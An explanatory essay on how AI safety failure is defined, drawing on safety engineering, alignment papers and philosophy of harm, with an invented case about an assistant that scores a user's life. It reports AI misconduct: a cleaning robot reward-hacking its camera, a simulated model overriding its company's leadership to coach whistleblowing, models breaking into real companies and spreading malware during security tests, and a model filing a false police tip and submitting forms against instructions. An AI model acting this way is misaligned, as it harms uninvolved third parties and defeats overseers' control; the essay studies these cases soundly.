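# What Counts as an AI Safety Failure: Definitions and Their Boundaries

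## What a definition of safety failure has to settle

In the loosest sense, an AI safety failure is a case where building or using an AI system goes wrong in a way that hurts people or could have hurt them. Most people who work on AI would probably accept that much, but a definition also has to specify what "goes wrong" means and what counts as hurting people. Researchers, incident databases and laws define these terms differently, so the same event can be a safety failure under one definition but not another.

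In *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, Scott and Yampolskiy (2019) list software that blocks mentions of the Tiananmen Square massacre on Chinese social media as an AI failure. They acknowledge that the software has exactly the effect its makers wanted, but they include it because many Western observers would consider the consequences socially harmful. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define a malfunction as a system's failure to operate as its developer or user intended. By that definition, the censorship software isn't malfunctioning, though it might fall under another of their categories, malicious use.

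### What depends on the definition

Reporting depends most obviously on the definition of a safety failure. Safety work in any field relies on people writing down what went wrong so that others can avoid it. In *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence*, a white paper from a 2023 workshop of AI researchers, lawyers and safety engineers, Einarsson, Azzo and Hammond want developers to have a record of past harms, sorted by the types of system that tend to cause them. If nobody recognises a harm as a failure, it never enters the record and the next developer can't learn from it. Similarly, if a law penalises companies for safety failures, or for hiding them, who has broken it depends on how it defines the term.

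The definition also affects research and funding, though less directly. In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a field's borders affect what its researchers read, whom they work with and who gets treated as an expert in public debate. They expect these effects to be stronger once journals, conferences and funding bodies have formed around those borders. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) argues for a clear line between accidental failures and deliberate attacks, partly because it would help funding agencies and foundations decide where to put their money.

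Governments have already changed which harms they count as AI safety problems. When Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak gave it a remit that ran from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks, The Independent reported. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. According to the government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". But the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said in the same release that the institute's work "won't change", so it is unclear how much its research changed with the name. Bengio and colleagues also narrowed the scope of their report. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but the 2026 edition leaves these to other bodies and covers only risks that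 arise at the frontier of AI capabilities.

### The vocabulary of safety engineering

Most of the words in this debate come from safety engineering, which developed after the Second World War through work on missiles, aircraft, chemical plants and nuclear power. Engineers don't use the words consistently either, but a car with computer-controlled brakes illustrates the common meanings well.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) follows an international standard that defines an error as either a human mistake or an incorrect system state, and a fault as the form the error takes in the software. For example, a programmer who enters the wrong braking force for wet roads has made an error, which can go unnoticed through months of dry weather.

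Then it rains, the driver presses the pedal, and the car takes far too long to stop, which is a failure. Many writers borrow their definition of failure from *Safeware*, a 1995 book by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson. As Scott and Yampolskiy quote it, a system or component fails when it does not or cannot "perform its expected function" for a set length of time in stated conditions. Ladkin, in a critique of Leveson's terms, quotes the same sentence with "intended" instead of "expected". The difference matters because an expectation could belong to the driver or the public, while an intended function suggests the designer's intention.

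The car is in a hazardous state while it rolls towards a pedestrian crossing, unable to stop in time. Leveson defines a hazard as a system state that will inevitably lead to an accident if conditions around the system are bad enough. If the crossing is empty, nobody gets hurt, so there has been a failure and a hazard but no accident. If someone is on the crossing, there is an accident, which Leveson defines as an undesired and unplanned event that causes at least a specified level of loss. People have to specify that level. As Ladkin points out, they also choose what to treat as a loss, and systems science can't determine this.

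Ladkin also found a problem with the definition of hazard. He described a toy world of three objects that change at random, one step at a time, and showed that a loss could occur there without any hazard beforehand. Just before the loss, there was only an even chance of it happening, even in the worst surroundings, so the state didn't meet the definition, which requires the loss to be inevitable. Other definitions avoid this problem by requiring only the potential to cause harm. One of them appears in *Safety aspects* (2014), also known as Guide 51, in which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC advise people who draft standards on how to deal with safety.

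ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm, and safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". A tolerable risk is one that people accept in a given context, "based on the current values of society". So a car with good brakes can count as safe even though such cars sometimes kill people. Because the public tends to misunderstand "safe" as "protected from all hazards", the guide recommends that standards say "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

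Other definitions of safety are stricter, or leave the judgement to someone else. In 1995, Leveson defined safety as freedom from accidents or losses, without mentioning what is tolerable. Leveson's *Safety-III* (2026) defines it as freedom from unacceptable losses "as identified by the system stakeholders", so the people with something at stake make the decision, rather than society at large. For AI, the choice is wider still. Einarsson and colleagues observe that a safe system might be one that does no harm, does more good than harm, does less harm than whatever it replaced, or even one that could do less harm in the future.

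Failures and accidents can each happen without the other. *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2003) gives the example of a chemical reactor in England where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred in the plant, the computer should leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm. One day, the computer had just added catalyst and begun to increase the cooling water when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and froze the controls, which kept the cooling water at a low rate. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air, even though every component had done what its specification required.

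This makes "safety failure" ambiguous. It can mean that something endangered people by not doing its job, which is failure in the engineer's sense. It can also mean that people suffered harm or intolerable risk, whether or not anything stopped working. The reactor accident is a safety failure only in the second sense, at least if the computer's job was to follow its instructions.

### Six questions that divide the definitions

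A definition based on intention has to settle whose intention counts. Bengio and colleagues refer to the "developer or user" in their definition of malfunction, which leaves open what happens when the two want different things. They define misalignment as an AI's tendency to act against human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) complained that the previous edition didn't make clear whose intentions and responsibilities mattered, and argued that ordinary users can't be expected to spot flaws that developers could foresee. Khlaaf thinks intention is the wrong test altogether, since a system can meet its specification perfectly and hurt people by doing so.

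A definition also has to settle whether intentional harm counts as a safety failure. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2024) treats unintended harm as a safety matter and maliciously intended harm as a security matter. Bengio and colleagues put both under safety.

A second disagreement is over which harms count and how large they have to be. ISO/IEC limit harm to injury or damage to people's health and damage to property or the environment. Habli notes that in discussions of AI, the list has grown to include discrimination, misinformation, loss of privacy and threats to democratic institutions. Bengio and colleagues, despite their narrower definition, include a section on risks to human autonomy, which they define as the effective capacity to form and act on one's own beliefs, values and goals without undue outside influence. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find that people in the field often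 speak as if it covered only catastrophes from future systems, and argue against this. The size of a harm is also hard to judge from its effect on one person. At the workshop that Einarsson and colleagues describe, the main example was a social media feed that makes one user worry about their body. The harm to that user may look small, but the feed reaches millions of people every day.

A definition also has to settle whether anyone must have been harmed yet. Leveson says that hospitals don't wait for a crisis before they start controlling infections, and safety engineers in general work on hazards to prevent accidents. But a record of failures serves a different purpose from a plan to prevent them, and the people who keep it may reasonably require that something has happened. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) uses a strict definition, in which an AI failure is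 unintended, incorrect or unsafe behaviour that results in immediate technical harm. The car that slid over an empty crossing might not count as a failure under this definition.

The word "immediate" in that definition also raises the question of whether a safety failure must be a single event. A brake failure happens at a particular time and place, as does an accident under Leveson's definition. But ISO/IEC allow that safety can also cover long-term health consequences, and Einarsson and colleagues argue that harms to society usually start small and build up as more people use a system. These harms, they say, come more often from systems that function correctly than from bugs or biased data. If they are right, a definition limited to single events will tend to miss such harms.

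A definition of safety failure has to settle how much the AI must have contributed. Habli distinguishes direct causation, as when software steers a driverless car, from indirect causation, as when software advises a doctor who makes the final decision. He wants both to count, and he would trace causes along the whole supply chain, from the collection of training data to what users do with the result. Dobbe argues that safety belongs to the whole arrangement of people and machines, never to the AI model alone. For example, a bad forecast from an AI model needn't endanger a flight, because pilots train for sudden changes in the weather, while a very accurate face recognition system can do grave harm if someone uses it to persecute a minority. Including more of the surrounding people and machines in the definition increases the number of failures and makes it harder to say which of them are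 failures of AI.

The last question, whether it matters that the victim agreed, gets the least attention in the engineering literature. Under ISO/IEC's definition, society's values determine which risks are tolerable, whether or not the particular person at risk consents. A supplier can't rely on warnings alone either, because under the guide, information for users ranks below safe design and protective devices and cannot replace either. Habli asks to whom a risk is unacceptable, and wants the people affected, or representatives they trust, to take part in the decision. He also mentions surgery, where the expected benefit may justify the incision, a physical harm that the surgeon intends. Most people would add that the patient agreed to the operation. How far agreement justifies a harm, and what makes it valid (roughly, that a competent person gives it with adequate information and freedom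 to refuse), are much less settled for software than for surgery.

### Mara and her assistant

The following case is invented. It is a difficult one because, unlike the car, it involves no crash and no complaint.

Mara adopts an AI assistant that plans her work, tells her what she can afford, and suggests which friends to call this week and which to leave for later. It also scores each of her weeks from 0 to 100. At first the score has little effect on her decisions, but after three years she bases them on it. She skips an old friend's birthday dinner because it would mean a late night, unplanned spending and a lower score. When asked how things are, she says she is satisfied.

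The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen has a name, value capture, for what happens when an outside, simplified version of a value comes to dominate a person's reasoning, and Mara's story is meant as an example of it. The story has four versions:

- In version 1, nobody ever told Mara about the scoring. The assistant uses the score to choose what to suggest, leaves the birthday dinner out of her plan, and she follows the plan. She lives by a number that she doesn't know exists.
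- In version 2, the provider told her everything about the scoring before she started, and she can leave freely whenever she likes.
- In version 3, the provider told her just as much, but she can't move her records to another service, challenge a score she thinks is wrong, or undo what she and the assistant have built on the scores over three years, such as her budget and her circle of friends.
- Version 4 is version 3 with a different kind of provider. In the first three versions nobody foresaw that Mara would come to live by the score. Here the company's managers did foresee it, and the company profits from the change in her.

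## Failure as a departure from what the designers intended

One way to define a safety failure is as behavior that the system's designers didn't want. The best-known definition of this kind comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which defines accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that results from poor design of an AI system. Poor design here includes giving the system the wrong objective, training it carelessly and making other implementation mistakes.

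At the time, much of the public discussion of AI accidents was about superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals. Amodei and colleagues thought this encouraged needless speculation, so they wrote about an office cleaning robot instead. Its designers could reward the wrong thing. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across the room will probably knock over a vase in its path, because breaking the vase doesn't affect its reward. The designers could also know what they want but find it impractical to check often, as when the robot has to work out which stray objects belong to somebody and can't keep asking. Or they could choose the right objective but train the robot on too little data, so that a habit it learned in an office becomes dangerous in a factory.

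The paper doesn't offer this as a definition of AI safety as a whole. It lists privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy as other subjects that deserve work, and mentions only in passing that people often call the reduction of accident risk "AI safety". Even so, the term came to refer to the narrower idea. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, describe the AI safety that preoccupies the field as preventing accidents in which a system departs unexpectedly from "designer intent".

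### What later definitions kept

Later writers mostly kept the reference to intention and added to it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) compares the 2016 list with one that Hendrycks and colleagues drew up in 2022. They still want an AI's goals to match what its designers intended, but also include the safety of the wider setting, such as cybersecurity threats that AI makes worse.

In 2025, *AI Safety vs. AI Security* distinguished the two fields by intention. It defines AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm to people, environments or institutions, and AI security as its ability to withstand intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. The paper illustrates the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. If noise on the line might garble it, Alice can attach a checksum, a number computed from the message, which Bob can recompute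 to see whether anything changed. This doesn't help against an attacker, who can alter the message and attach a new checksum to match. Alice then needs a code that depends on a secret key, even though the damage to the message may be the same.

The border between safety and security is not always clear. The paper says that when a hacker takes over a driverless car and crashes it, the security breach has caused a safety failure. But the hacker meant to crash the car, so the harm is "unintended" only from the designers' point of view. The Chinese censorship software on Scott and Yampolskiy's list is even harder to classify. Its makers intended its effect, so the harm isn't unintended, and nobody attacked the software, so it isn't a security problem either. A system that its own makers build to do harm seems to belong to neither field.

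Other recent definitions rely less on intention. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* counts incorrect or unsafe behaviour as a failure whether or not it was intended, and includes weaknesses that attackers exploit on purpose. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat the problems described by Amodei and colleagues as one of several routes to catastrophe. Another is human misuse, which they say may begin with a system "working exactly as intended".

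### Three meanings of "intended"

"Intended" can refer to the designer's goal, the user's instruction, or the behaviour that the specification rewards. Suppose the company that makes the cleaning robot wants its customers to have clean offices. Its engineers turn this goal into a reward for every minute the robot's camera detects no mess. An office manager then tells the robot to clear the meeting room by nine.

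If the robot switches off its camera, it collects the full reward while the office stays dirty. Amodei and colleagues call this reward hacking. The robot has done what the specification rewards but defeated the designer's goal and ignored the manager. If it clears the room by nine but throws away somebody's notes, it has followed the manager's instruction literally, though the manager surely didn't mean that.

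The 2016 definition describes an accident as a case where a designer had an objective in mind, "perhaps informally specified", and the system produced harmful and unexpected results. This is broader than the engineer's idea of failure as not meeting a specification. The computer in the English chemical plant met its specification, but its behaviour was still unintended, because nobody who designed the plant wanted the reactor to overheat.

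The drawback of this breadth is that an informal goal is hard to check. The designers are best placed to say what they had in mind, but after an accident they have reasons to remember it favourably. With ordinary software, an investigator can at least read the program. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* points out that a machine-learning system learns its control structure through training and stores it in weights that people can't readily interpret, so there may be no written statement of the intended behaviour.

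Amodei and colleagues use both "unintended" and "unexpected", but the two words mean different things. People often foresee a side effect without aiming at it. In version 4 of Mara's story, the managers foresaw that she would come to live by the score. If they never aimed at this, the change in her is unintended but not unexpected. Under a definition that requires surprise, a company could keep an unintended harm from counting as an accident just by predicting it.

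### Intent alignment and impact alignment

Alignment researchers draw a related distinction between intent alignment and impact alignment. A system is intent aligned if it tries to do what the person or organisation it acts for (its principal) wants. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) quotes the researcher Evan Hubinger's definition of an impact-aligned agent as one that takes no actions "that we would judge to be bad/problematic/dangerous/catastrophic". Impact alignment therefore depends on how the system's actions look to people other than its principal.

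An AI can be intent aligned without being impact aligned, and the reverse. Suppose an estate agent uses an AI assistant to answer questions about a flat with a damp problem, and tells it not to mention the damp unless a buyer asks. The assistant complies, a family buys the flat, and their child's asthma gets worse. The assistant is intent aligned with the estate agent because it did what they wanted. It isn't impact aligned, at least if the family is among the people whose judgment of the outcome counts. An assistant that told every buyer about the damp would be impact aligned, but it would be disobeying the estate agent.

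Whether the obedient assistant counts as a failure under the intent-based definition depends on what the company that made it intended. If the company trained it to be honest with everyone, it has departed from its design, even though the user is delighted. If the company left honesty up to its customers, the assistant worked as designed, and the family's misfortune isn't an AI accident.

Researchers have tested something close to the disobedient assistant in a simulation. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported on research in which Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, raised concerns with the company's leadership. A simulated version of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, reviewed the evidence and rejected the concerns. Claude then helped an employee challenge an apparent cover-up and coached them in whistleblowing. The lead researcher, Aengus Lynch, called this "clearly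 an example of AI out of control", even if the motives were ethical.

Anthropic uses the term agentic misalignment for a model that acts on its own motivation against a user's instructions, and the whistleblowing fits that description. It doesn't so clearly fit the 2016 definition of an accident, which requires harm as well as a departure from intention. Lynch's worry is easier to understand as one about a hazard, since a model that overrides people for good reasons in one case might do so for bad reasons in another.

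### Harm from systems that work as designed

Raji and Dobbe tested the 2016 categories on AI products that companies had already deployed. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software hadn't identified her as a pedestrian, and the human operator was distracted by a phone. Uber's managers could review how operators behaved but rarely did, and the US National Transportation Safety Board attributed the crash to the company's "inadequate safety culture". In a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have taken over but didn't, and the board named overreliance on automation as one of the causes. Raji and Dobbe stress that both companies were in effect testing unfinished products on public roads, where such errors were to be expected.

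The deaths in these two crashes still count as unintended harm under the definition, because nobody at Uber or Tesla wanted anyone to die. But the definition focuses attention on flaws in the objective or the training, and an engineer who searched only for those would have missed what the investigators blamed.

The objection is stronger for harms that come from a company's choices. In the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's recommendations, outsiders worked with subscribers' records, and a class action accused Netflix of exposing private information. Better recommendations were what the company wanted. Raji and Dobbe argue that the people who control a system sometimes set its priorities in knowing opposition to the well-being of people with less influence, and they criticise the 2016 framework for assuming that designers mean well. They also count harms from the making of a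 system, such as the exploitation of badly paid workers who label disturbing material, or the collection of millions of faces to train face recognition. These harms involve no departure from the plan. (Whether they belong to AI safety at all is a question for harm-based definitions.)

One of their cases has the opposite problem. A cancer centre in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a version of IBM's Watson that advised on treatment. Privacy law prevented the system from using patient records, so it relied on official guidelines and journal articles, and it was too general and too slow to adapt to new treatments. The programme ended before any doctor trusted the tool enough to use it on real patients. The designers certainly didn't intend this, but because no patient was harmed, it looks more like an expensive disappointment than an accident.

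Mitelut and colleagues go further than Raji and Dobbe, because their argument applies even when the designers are benevolent and the system does what people want. Safety research usually treats human intentions as fixed inputs that the system should satisfy. But people's wants depend partly on their surroundings, which include any AI that advises them every day. If a system's task is to satisfy people's preferences, changing the preferences can be easier than changing the world. Repeated recommendations can also greatly narrow the options a person considers. Both effects can occur without anyone intending them and without the system seeking power.

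To show how this could happen, Mitelut and colleagues simulated agents that learn from experience while an AI recommends actions to them. The simulated AI was truthful and never coerced anyone. Small random biases still grew through repetition, and the agents' values could change drastically even when the AI's influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. The simulations are good evidence that the mechanism is possible, but because the environments are very simple and the researchers are concerned with future superhuman systems rather than today's chatbots, they are poor evidence of how often it happens to people.

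Mitelut and colleagues want the preservation of agency to be a separate and primary goal. They anticipate and reject the reply that nobody who asks for help intends to lose control of their life, so a truly intent-aligned system would protect their agency anyway. Amodei and colleagues argue similarly about the vase when they say the designer really wants the robot to do the task "subject to common-sense constraints". Mitelut and colleagues point out that most safety research relies on people to judge whether a system is behaving well, and those people may approve of the result if the system has changed what they want. This seems right to me in Mara's case too, or at least her satisfaction after three years can't settle whether the assistant has served the intentions she started with.

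### The case for a narrow definition

Defenders of the intent-based definition can accept much of this and still argue that the definition picks out problems engineers know how to work on. Amodei and colleagues chose their five problems because researchers could start experimenting on them straight away. They also hoped that solutions would carry over from one task to another, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. Nobody can experiment in the same way on the ambitions of a company's management. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* similarly argues that someone who is good at stopping accidental errors may not be good at stopping attackers, and that vague terms make it harder to match the method to the problem.

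This is a good reason to keep a research field narrow, but a weaker reason to define failure just as narrowly, because a harm doesn't become less serious when it's hard to study in a laboratory. The narrow problems also involve questions of value. To stop a robot causing side effects, Amodei and colleagues consider penalising it for changing its environment, which requires a baseline to measure the change against. A robot that suddenly stops moving is an odd baseline if the robot is carrying something heavy. They also concede that "if everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it", and that what engineers want to avoid is harm to other people's interests. An engineer can't tell from the designer's intention alone which side effects harm those interests.

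### Break-ins during security tests

In 2026, Anthropic reported several cases in which its models broke into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. In each test, a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the company and a testing partner.

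Three of the cases appear in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July. One model attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published malicious software that 15 real systems downloaded and ran, and then got into a security company's systems. A third broke into an unrelated company's systems but stopped after concluding in its reasoning that the target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed anything.

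Whether the models violated the intention behind the test depends on whose intention counts. Anthropic wanted a sealed test, so the break-ins defeated the designer's goal. But the models were told to get the hidden information, with no limits on where to look, and success was measured by whether they retrieved it. They arguably followed the instructions and met the specification. The organisations they broke into had no part in the test, and nobody had considered their intentions.

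Anthropic changed its diagnosis within six weeks. In July it called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software and set-up around the model. On 9 September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it added a fourth case and withdrew that judgement. It now blamed biased reasoning, in which the models read the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to carry on despite possible harm.

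The change came partly from experiments. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of its run and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the setting was real made little difference, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The model that had stopped by itself in July's account carried on in most reruns. In a simulated version of such a test, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, against roughly 30% for two newer models. These results are hard to explain by the misconfiguration alone, since the models behaved differently under the same conditions. However, behaviour in a simulation may not carry over to the real internet.

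Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another case, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The model had internet access by design, so no misconfiguration was to blame.

The 2016 definition covers the break-ins under either diagnosis, since they were harmful and Anthropic didn't want them. But training that leaves a model reckless is the kind of poor design that Amodei and colleagues had in mind, while a wrong network setting is a more ordinary mistake. Anthropic now accepts both diagnoses, agreeing that the break-ins wouldn't have happened in a properly sealed test and that the models should have behaved better in an unsealed one. Most of the evidence so far comes from Anthropic, which has signed an agreement with METR, an independent evaluation organisation, to investigate.

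### A false tip to the police

The harm was much smaller in a case from Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026). On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. The page didn't describe a suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

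Here too, the answer depends on whose intention counts. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the instructions, which barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things or making destructive submissions. They didn't rule out sending forms. The model may therefore have followed its instructions literally, unless a false murder tip counts as destructive, but it plainly did something Anthropic didn't want. In a separate test, the same model departed from its instructions as well as the goal. It was told to stop before the final submission but submitted forms anyway, apparently because it expected another confirmation page.

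The tip went to spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic described the impact of this and similar cases as minimal, and judged them much less severe than the break-ins. If "harmful" means that somebody suffered a loss, the false tip barely qualifies as an accident under the 2016 definition, even though it clearly departed from what the designers intended. It makes more sense as a hazard, because a similar tip that got past the spam filter could have sent detectives looking for a witness who didn't exist. The police took it more seriously. They objected to an AI system presenting invented information as if it came from someone with knowledge of a killing, and they called the two months it took to detect and report the tip "unacceptable".

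## What it means to be harmed

The 2016 definition of an accident requires harm, and most other definitions of a safety failure use the word too, but it can be hard to apply. Some of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into hadn't noticed and may have lost nothing. They could still object to the intrusion, but whether it harmed them depends on how harm is defined.

### Setbacks and wrongs

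To harm someone can mean to set back their interests or to wrong them, roughly to treat them unjustly. The American philosopher of law Joel Feinberg drew this distinction in *Harm to Others* (1984), where he asked which harms justify the state in restricting people's freedom. He answered that only harms in both senses do, so harm in his strict sense is a wrongful setback to a person's interests.

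A setback to someone's interests and a wrong can each happen without the other. Cohen (2018), in *Harm*, repeats Feinberg's example of a person so frail that a sneeze could knock them over. The fall sets back their interests, but the sneezer hasn't wronged them. The usual example of a wrong without a setback is harmless trespass, where someone enters another person's property and leaves it as it was. Healey discusses a view on which this is a wrong only because society has conventions about property. A break-in that caused the company no loss looks like harmless trespass. But Cohen would probably call it a very small harm, because an intruder sets back the owner's interest in controlling what happens on their property.

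In *Harm and Self-Interest*, Feinberg says that a person has an interest in something when they stand to gain or lose by how it turns out. People have an interest in what they need for almost any goal, such as health and enough money, whether or not they want it. Other interests come from long-term goals, such as raising a family or writing a book, and end if the person stops wanting the goal.

Feinberg concludes that corrupting someone's character harms them only if they already had a stake in being good. By the same reasoning, Mara's assistant harms her by weakening her friendships only if she had a stake in them, as she presumably did when she started. (Whether it still harms her once she has stopped caring depends on whether her old or her new values count.)

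Feinberg also says that an earthquake can defeat a person's interests but only human beings can invade them, and that harm in the usual legal sense requires an invasion. If so, an AI model can't harm anyone in that sense, and the break-ins count as harms only if they can be traced to the people who built the models or ran the tests.

Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, argues that Feinberg's definition of harm depends too much on blame. In an essay on lawsuits over "wrongful life", Feinberg required a harmful act to be intentional, reckless or negligent, and to have no excuse or justification. Perry objects that someone who damages another person's interests has harmed them even if nobody was at fault. Feinberg's condition would also rule out strict liability, under which a company can owe compensation without having been careless. Perry's version is more practical for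 accident investigators, who usually need to record a harm before they know whom to blame.

### Worse off than what?

To call something a setback, one has to say where the person would otherwise have been. According to the counterfactual comparative account of harm, an event harms a person if they would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, call this the most widely accepted definition. As a formula:

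harm = max(0, welfare in the alternative − actual welfare)

The "max" makes the harm zero, rather than negative, when the person is better off than they would have been in the alternative.

Suppose Tom, who is in debt, takes advice from an AI system and ends the year with a welfare of 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. He would have reached 50 with no adviser, and 75 with a better-designed one that didn't steer him towards expensive loans. Compared with no adviser, the harm is max(0, 50 − 60) = 0, and he has gained 10 points. Compared with the better adviser, the harm is max(0, 75 − 60) = 15. Tom's welfare is 60 in both calculations, so the difference in harm comes entirely from the choice of baseline.

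Another possible baseline is Tom's past. If he was at 65 when the year began and then lost his job, he is 5 points worse off than he was. Perry prefers this kind of comparison, which he calls historical worsening, as long as the event in question caused the decline. Under that condition, the adviser is not to blame for the lost job. Feinberg's case of a kidnapped model is awkward for this view. The kidnapper prevents her from entering the Miss America pageant, where she would have won a million dollars. She is no poorer than before, yet Feinberg thinks the kidnapper has clearly harmed her.

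### Two formal definitions

Richens and colleagues turned the comparative account into something a computer can calculate. They start with a causal model, which is a set of equations for how each part of a situation depends on the others. They then choose a default action, such as giving no treatment. Given what the AI did and what happened next, the model provides the probability of each outcome that might have followed from the default action. The harm is the average shortfall:

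harm = sum over possible alternatives of [probability × max(0, welfare in the alternative − actual welfare)]

Their main example is a disease that kills half of the people who get it. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way, 80% of patients survive, so a system that compares only survival rates can't tell the treatments apart. But treatment 1 kills nobody, so its expected harm is zero and its expected benefit is 0.3. Of the 20% whom treatment 2 kills, half would have recovered untreated, so its expected harm is 0.1 and its expected benefit is 0.4. The net gain is 0.3 for both. Similarly, measuring only the average effect of an AI adviser could show that it improves its users' lives but miss that it makes a tenth of them worse off.

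The definition also separates harm from bad luck. In another example, an AI assistant manages Alice's investment and can make a trade that is certain to add $10 to the return. An assistant that penalises risk will shrink or even cancel the investment rather than make that trade, because it counts every possible loss as if its own actions had caused it. An assistant that penalises harm never reduces her expected return, because it counts only the losses that its actions add.

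*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a default level of welfare instead of a default action. On its definition, an action harms a person if it leaves them below that level and if taking it rather than some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one. If the default for Tom is 50, he is above it, so the adviser hasn't harmed him. If the default is 75, he is below it, and whether the adviser harmed him depends on the alternatives in the model. The adviser harmed him if the model includes the better-designed adviser, but not if the only alternative is no adviser, because he would then have been worse off, at 50.

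Beckers and colleagues argue that measuring harm against a default action gives the wrong answer when the default itself goes badly. For example, a doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes a standard drug, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default, the formula gives zero harm because the doctor took the default action. Richens and colleagues reply that someone who asks whether the drug harmed the patient is comparing it with no treatment, so no treatment should be the default. This gives the right answer, but only because they chose the default to suit the question.

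### Failing to benefit someone

A common objection to the comparative account is that it implies that failing to benefit someone always harms them. In the standard example, Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but most people wouldn't say that Batman harmed him.

Both formal definitions deal with this through the default. For Richens and colleagues, the default action is not giving the clubs, so keeping them causes no harm. If a shop assistant kept clubs that a customer had already paid for, that would be a harm, because the default would be to hand them over. Beckers and colleagues set Robin's default welfare at what he has without the clubs. They would raise it if Batman were a professional golfer who bought clubs for Robin, his caddy, every season. For the same reason, they think a customer who leaves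 no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one.

Richens and colleagues describe a harder case. Alice has no duty to give Bob her golf clubs, and she keeps them. Eve then robs Bob, which she wouldn't have dared to do if he had been holding a club. Eve surely harmed Bob, so the default welfare must be higher than his welfare after the robbery. But then Alice also counts as having harmed him, because he is below the default and would have been better off with the clubs. Comparing each person's action with a default action avoids this, since Alice's default can be to keep her clubs and Eve's can be to leave Bob alone.

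Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, is more willing to accept the odd result. If Batman really would have given Robin the clubs and then changed his mind, Hanna thinks he did harm Robin slightly. For readers who can't accept that, he suggests counting a loss as a harm only if it reaches a certain size.

This matters for AI because almost any product could have been more helpful. If an adviser that raises Tom from 50 to 60 harms him simply because someone could have built a better one, then nearly every adviser harms its users. Choosing 75 as the baseline requires a further reason, such as a promise in the company's advertising or a design standard that the company ignored.

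### Harms that would have happened anyway

The comparative account can also miss harms that seem obvious. In one example, Batman dies of a heart attack a moment before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. He would have died anyway, so on the simple version of the account the heart attack did not harm him. Philosophers call this pre-emption. A company could use the same reasoning to defend a harmful chatbot, by arguing that its users would otherwise have used a rival's chatbot that was just as bad.

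Beckers and colleagues answer with a more careful test of causation. They hold fixed the fact that the cannonball didn't kill Batman, and ask what would have happened without the heart attack. He would have lived, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him. Richens and colleagues get a similar result by measuring only an action's direct effect, not its effect on what others do. On either approach, the company can't point to its rival to show that it did no harm.

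But sometimes the effect on others is what matters. In one case from Richens and colleagues, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. In another, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't stop her, shoots Bob to spare him. The two cases have the same causal structure, yet Alice seems to harm Bob in the first and not in the second. Richens and colleagues conclude that direct harm and total harm differ, and that people have to say which they mean. Beckers and colleagues worry that this gives the modeler too much freedom to get the answer they want.

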